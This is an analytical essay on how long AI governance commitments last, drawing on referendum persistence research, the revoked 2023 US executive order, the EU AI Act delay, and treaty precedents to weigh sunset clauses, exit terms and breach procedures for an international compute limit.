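In work at Stanford, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff traced more than 800 state policies that had been the subject of close American referendums since 1900. He found that passing a policy raised the chance that it was in operation 20, 40 or even 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points (his summary is reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*, 2023). He studied close votes because popular laws are more likely both to pass and to survive, so counting the old laws still in force would not isolate the effect of passing them. A proposal that gets 50.5 percent of the vote is probably much like one that gets 49.5 percent, so a later difference between the two groups is mostly due to the result itself.

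After a century, just under 80 percent of the policies that had narrowly passed were in place, compared with just under 40 percent of those that had narrowly failed. An 80 percent survival rate over 100 years means an average loss of about 0.2 percent a year. Many of the failed proposals passed in the first few decades after their defeat, and then the gap between the two groups stayed fairly steady.

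Freitas-Groff argues that the policies last because people stop paying attention. He found no sign that voters had come to like the policies, or that the policies had created their own supporters. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a limit on AI to last, but it also means a policy can stay in force for decades without most people wanting it.

However, AI limits may be less durable than the typical policy in his study. Policies that received more news coverage before the vote, or that directly affected more people, persisted less. AI companies are also unlikely to forget a rule that costs them billions. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) found that defeated campaigns often try again. Municipalities that narrowly rejected a land conservation measure later held about 0.5 more such referendums. Companies that failed to stop an AI law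 could likewise keep trying to overturn it.

A law can also stay in force but lose its effect. A ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP might remain in force until 2046, long after developers had learned to build dangerous models with less computation. Freitas-Groff would still count the ban as a policy in operation.

Eric Patashnik's 2008 book *Reforms at Risk* compares major American reforms and puts more weight on who gains from them. The 1978 deregulation of airlines lasted partly because Congress abolished the agency that had controlled fares and airlines built new businesses around the freedom to set their own. A 1996 law meant to phase out farm subsidies did not last. Farmers were still organised, and when prices fell, Congress soon sent them extra money. This does not necessarily contradict Freitas-Groff, who measured averages across hundreds of policies, most of them less contested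 than farm subsidies. A limit on frontier AI would probably be closer to Patashnik's cases.

### Making a promise harder to drop

Drafters can use several devices to protect a commitment, but a determined government can get round each of them.

| Device | What it adds | How a later government could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Repeal needs a vote in the legislature | Postpone the dates, or stop enforcing the law |
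| Independent body | Somebody outside government keeps reporting | Appoint friendly members, or cut the budget |
| Groups with a stake | Repeal meets organised opposition | Compensate them, or favour a richer group |
| Funding set in advance | Work continues without a yearly decision | Take the money back by law |
| Scheduled review | Critics have a reason to wait rather than demand repeal | Appoint reviewers who want to end the policy |

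Targets for building data centres create supporters almost automatically, because builders, chip suppliers and towns with new data centres all want the spending to continue. A commitment to limit AI development has fewer natural supporters. Auditors, inspectors and companies that do well selling existing models would gain from it, but these groups might defend the limit even after the danger had passed. Finke, who compares ways to end an international limit on AI, warns that somebody could spend heavily to keep it in place even after safe development had become possible.

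Money set aside at the start is harder to cut than a yearly grant. An inspection office that costs 50 million dollars a year in today's money needs a billion dollars over 20 years, but an endowment of about 744 million would be enough if its investments earned 3 percent a year above inflation. A legislature could still seize the fund, but it would have to do so openly. Most governments would probably find 744 million dollars hard to raise at once, and a levy on AI companies would be easier, although the income would fall if the companies moved away.

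A scheduled review can be set up through a review clause, which leaves a policy in force unless somebody changes it, or a sunset clause, which ends the policy unless somebody renews it. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) recommends both as automatic triggers for reassessment, so that obsolete rules do not survive through inertia. But under a sunset clause, inertia can also end a good rule. If a legislature misses 30 percent of its deadlines because it is too divided or busy to act, a law that needs renewal after 5, 10 and 15 years has only a 34 percent chance of lasting 20 years, even if a majority always supports it. With a review clause, the same law would stay in force when the legislature missed a deadline.

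### The American order of 2023

President Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than 15 months. He signed it on 30 October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the government and to share the results of their safety tests. Republicans had promised to repeal it in their July 2024 platform.

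Trump could revoke Biden's AI order with just a signature because Biden had acted without Congress. The Commerce Department had proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024 but did not finish it before Biden left office. A finished rule would have been somewhat harder to remove. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains that an American agency that issues substantive rules must normally publish a draft and invite comments, and that the White House budget office reviews significant ones. Withdrawing a rule normally takes the same steps, which would have delayed Trump by months rather than years. The law also exempts rules on military and foreign affairs, which AI rules may well concern.

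The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up around the time of the order, survived under a new name and with a changed mission. It had staff and expertise that the new government could use, whereas the reporting duties had mainly imposed costs on companies.

*Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of how the public can see and challenge official uses of AI, concludes that the form of a measure decides how long its protection lasts. According to the study, rights to challenge decisions are quick to create but easy to revoke under an executive measure, and slower to create but more durable under a statute. But in its own cases, executive measures that made AI visible to the public lasted through changes of administration, while the EU postponed duties it had written into law. Canada's planned AI law lapsed in January 2025 before taking effect. A statute is generally safer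 than an executive measure, but a government that waits for a statute may end up with no measure in place.

### Europe's postponement

The EU kept its AI Act but delayed some of its rules. The rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that selects job applicants or assesses credit, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A regulation that took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline, moved this to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI in products such as toys and medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

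According to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*, Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, said the delay was "not about backing down from the rules" and that companies first needed technical standards and guidelines. The same article cites media reports of lobbying by large technology companies and concerns in Washington. Companies did face a practical problem, though. Joerg Heidrich, an IT lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, considered the original date practically impossible to meet. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU gained time but left the law's real problem, overregulation, mostly unchanged.

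A 16-month delay can have effects that last much longer. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the Act covers a high-risk system already on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private company could therefore start selling a recruitment tool in November 2027 and stay outside the high-risk rules as long as it left the design largely unchanged. Legal 500 also advises companies not to expect another extension, because the new dates are fixed and do not depend on when the standards are ready, although the old dates were also fixed and were still postponed.

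A statute still protected the policy better than an executive order would have. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 and needed about eight months to get it through Parliament and the member states. The duties for general-purpose models, which matter most for frontier AI, stayed on schedule, and the EU's AI Office gained new powers.

A deadline is weak if it depends on somebody else's unfinished work. The EU could have set an earlier deadline for the standards and prepared simpler interim rules in case the standards were late. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 would then not have seen less careful competitors get another 16 months.

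### Conditions for loosening a limit

The parties to a restraint commitment also have to decide what would justify ending it. Finke distinguishes relaxation conditions, which loosen a restriction, from termination conditions, which end the agreement permanently. He assumes a cap on training computation that the NATO countries and China have signed but a few weaker states have not.

He judges each condition by four criteria. It should be accurate, meaning it is met only when the risks really have been addressed, even if companies try to satisfy it artificially. It should be verifiable, so that there is no doubt about whether it has been met. It should preserve sovereignty by giving a state a way out if its own view of the risks changes. Finally, it should have precedent, meaning that this kind of condition has succeeded in earlier treaties.

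| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
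| Parties specify the condition later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Finke gives only the order, so the scoring here is an illustration. "High" earns three points, "medium" two and "low" one, and the criteria have weights of four, three, two and one in that order. Progress in preparedness then scores highest, with 23 points out of 30. If all the criteria count equally, a fixed time limit scores highest instead. Governments that worry less about AI may therefore prefer a fixed time limit.

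Some of the grades look generous. Finke grades an absence of incidents "medium" for accuracy, although he doubts that a safe record under a limit shows that AI would be safe without one. Somebody who wanted to keep the limit could also cause an incident on purpose. The condition might never be met, since one database counted 370 AI incidents in 2025.

"Preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, for example with sudden job losses. It is hard to turn into a test. Finke describes an experiment in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If the first test had counted as proof of preparedness, the treaty would have loosened the limit because of safeguards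 that soon failed.

A council of experts could judge the evidence as a whole, but its members might be more or less cautious than the governments that appointed them. If the treaty obliged governments to follow the council, some might refuse to sign. If the treaty instead required a joint global AI project before any relaxation of the limit, a country whose participation the project needed could keep the limit in force by staying out.

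### Five years, two more and four months

Finke proposes an agreement that ends after five years. During that time, a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the agreement, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties must then agree to these conditions. If they cannot, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state may leave earlier because of extraordinary events if it gives four months' notice.

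The idea of postponing the conditions comes from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. Its members first committed mainly to research, and agreed to binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke reverses the order because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins. The limit would apply from the start, and only the rules for relaxing it would come later.

He gives no reason for choosing five years or two. Five years seems short for setting up an international organisation and getting rival states to accept its conditions, but it is a long time in AI. If training efficiency triples every year, an unchanged limit would become 2,187 times looser after seven years through the drift described earlier, so the agreement also needs a way to tighten the limit.

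A more serious weakness is that the two-year extension requires agreement, so a state that wants the limit to end can reject every proposed condition and then refuse to extend. Finke recognises part of this problem, noting that developers who expect a time limit to run out can prepare for its end, and that interest groups know exactly when to lobby. A safer rule would keep the limit in force until the parties agreed on how to relax it, although fewer states might sign.

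Finke bases the four-month notice period on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction so far took about four months, and the fastest planned at gigawatt scale will take twelve. A member that gave notice when construction began would therefore be free to act before the outsider could catch up. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, 28 percent had notice periods of four months or less.

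The four-month notice period depends on those assumptions. If construction becomes faster, four months will be too long. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw. The notice period also gives the remaining members little protection from the state that leaves, which could spend the four months preparing and start a large training run the day after.

### How earlier treaties ended

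None of the eight treaties or treaty systems that Finke surveyed sets a condition for declaring the whole agreement finished. They mostly say how long it lasts or how a state may leave. (In a few places, the table follows the treaties and official notices rather than his survey, which for example gives six months' notice for the Non-Proliferation Treaty instead of three.)

| Treaty | Planned duration | Notice | What happened |
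|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, signed 1922 | To the end of 1936, then until a party gives notice | 2 years | Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended on 31 December 1936 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force 1970 | 25 years; in 1995 the members extended it without limit, and without a vote | 3 months | North Korea announced its exit in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in force 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left in June 2002 |
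| START, in force 1994 | 15 years, with five-year extensions | 6 months | It expired in December 2009 |
| New START, in force 2011 | 10 years, with up to 5 more | 3 months | It expired in February 2026 |

The naval treaty is the closest parallel to a compute threshold, because it set numerical limits on technology that countries had not yet built. It capped new battleships at 35,000 tons. Less than a year after it ended, Japan started building the *Yamato*, which was almost twice as heavy. The treaty's fixed end date meant that it delayed the arms race, but countries still had reasons to compete when it expired. Still, the limits held back battleship building for over a decade, and a similar delay could be valuable for AI if researchers used the time well.

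START and New START show the risk of leaving a renewal until the last moment. START expired 14 months before New START took effect, and in between the United States and Russia had no treaty right to inspect each other's nuclear forces. In 2021 they extended New START only two days before it would have expired. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty allowed no further extension, and no successor was in force when it ended in 2026.

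The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had unlimited duration, but either side could leave if it decided that "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States, saying the treaty stopped the country from developing defences against terrorists and hostile states. A future president could easily say the same about a limit on AI. Even so, the treaty lasted almost 30 years, longer than either START agreement.

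North Korea exploited a gap in the rules on notice. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the decision one day before it was due to take effect. When it announced its exit again in January 2003, it claimed that it needed to give only one more day of notice. Many countries still do not accept that it left lawfully, but it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. An AI treaty should state that a suspended notice period restarts in full, and that inspectors keep their access until that period ends.

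A treaty could leave out an exit clause, but its members might still be able to leave. Under the general law of treaties, a state usually cannot leave a treaty without an exit clause unless the parties meant to allow it. However, a state may argue that circumstances have fundamentally changed. Finke thinks an outsider close to overtaking the members might be such a change. If no court can enforce the treaty, a lawful exit with a notice period is better than a secret violation.

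### When somebody suspects a breach

Agreements can also end because the parties mishandle a suspected violation. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes a procedure for handling suspected violations, based on the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention but faster.

1. Query. A state tells the suspected party and the treaty's Executive Council what worries it. The suspected party must acknowledge this within 36 hours.
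2. Clarification. The suspected party explains itself within five days. The chemical convention allows ten.
3. Inspection. If the council agrees, the host country must open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, others may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it.
4. Finding. The council decides whether there was a violation.
5. Penalty. The council can order more monitoring, make the party give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, it can recommend cyberattacks or military strikes on AI facilities.

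The third step has a major weakness, because an inspection needs consensus in the council. The United States and China are the council's first two members, so either could block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. An AI treaty should copy that rule, or at least deny the suspected party a vote.

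Even a fast procedure may be too slow for AI. In the six days that clarification and access can take, a data centre with 100 MW of computing power could perform about 20 training runs at the treaty's limit. Another article of the draft offers a partial solution, which is to make operators switch off chips when inspectors cannot be sure what the chips are doing. If this rule applied automatically to chips under a formal query, a state would no longer benefit from delay. But a state could then use false accusations to shut down a rival's chips, so the treaty would need to limit the number of queries and make states that abuse them pay compensation.

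The draft's article on disputes does not require the council to publish its finding, but it should, even if some of the evidence stays secret. Otherwise, each government can tell its own public that it won. The finding should use fixed terms that distinguish a proven violation from an unresolved concern.

Penalties should match the violation. A state that files a declaration a week late might receive a public warning. If a state refuses access to a site, the chips there could stay off until inspectors arrive. For a hidden training run, the council could demand the hardware and the resulting model, and call for sanctions if the state refused. Ending the treaty would be a poor penalty, because a state that cheated to escape the limit would then be free of it.

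The same order works for a company. The monitor asks a question, the company answers by a set date, an auditor checks the records, and the monitor publishes a finding before anyone imposes a fine. This gives the company a fair chance to explain an innocent fault, and the public learns the result either way.

### Long and fixed, or short and renewable

Some researchers doubt that AI rules should stay fixed for long. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that open-ended standards, which let regulators decide when to act, may on balance be better than detailed prescriptions. Regulators would need to keep collecting evidence on what AI can do. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* likewise holds that an agency certifying AI models must be able to restructure its process as the technology advances. A short commitment can also be easier to agree on, because governments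 with doubts know they can leave soon.

The case for long commitments starts from time inconsistency, the problem that a government may later want to abandon a limit it once supported. If a limit must be renewed every five years, some government will eventually find it inconvenient and can let it lapse by doing nothing. Companies that expect a limit to end may stockpile chips instead of adapting. A long commitment also gives people a reason to train as inspectors or invest in safety research, since they can expect the work to continue.

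Renewal deadlines can greatly shorten a policy's expected life. A 20-year law with a 2 percent yearly risk of repeal has a 67 percent chance of lasting its full term. Suppose a five-year law has half that yearly risk but must be renewed three times to last 20 years, with an 80 percent chance of success each time. Its chance of lasting that long is about 42 percent. To match the 20-year law, each renewal would need about a 93 percent chance of success.

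But a lasting rule is worth having only if it still does some good, and supporters of flexible rules are right that measures and methods go out of date. Their case for reopening the basic duty every few years is weaker, because dangerous models need independent checks whichever test is current.

It therefore makes sense to fix the duty for a long time and let the technical details change. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) gives its highest grade for review to policies that name the technological advances that would trigger a review. Naming triggers in advance conflicts slightly with the call for open-ended standards. A commitment could combine the two by fixing what triggers a review and leaving the outcome to the reviewers. The following wording is an example.

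> The limit applies until 31 December 2046. An independent body reviews it every five years, and within 90 days if a permitted model passes any test in the annex. The body may replace the tests and tighten the limit. The parties may relax the limit or end it early only by a two-thirds vote after a published review. If they do not vote, the limit continues. A party may leave because of extraordinary events if it gives four months' notice and publishes its reasons. A suspended notice starts again from the beginning.

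Under this rule, the limit stays in place if governments are indecisive or distracted. If AI had become safe and the parties still could not assemble the two-thirds needed to end it, people would go without useful medicines and services. The drafters have to decide whether that is worse than ending the limit too early, which could lead to the feared catastrophe. Parties can correct an unnecessary delay at their next vote, but they could not undo the catastrophe that way.
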